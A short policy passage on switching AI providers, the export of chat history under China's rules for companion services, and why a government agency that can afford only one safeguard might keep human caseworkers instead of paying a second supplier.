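Users who can switch providers are protected from a company that raises its prices or changes its model. China's rules require companion services to let users copy their chat history. This makes it easier to leave, but the history doesn't include the personality users have grown used to. A government agency can keep its own copies of its rules, data and test cases, and pay a second supplier to handle some of the claims. This costs more than using one supplier, and staff have to learn both systems.

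Being able to switch providers helps people leave a company, but not do without AI. An agency that can afford only one of these measures should probably keep its caseworkers, because a right to a human decision does little good once nobody there knows how to decide a claim.
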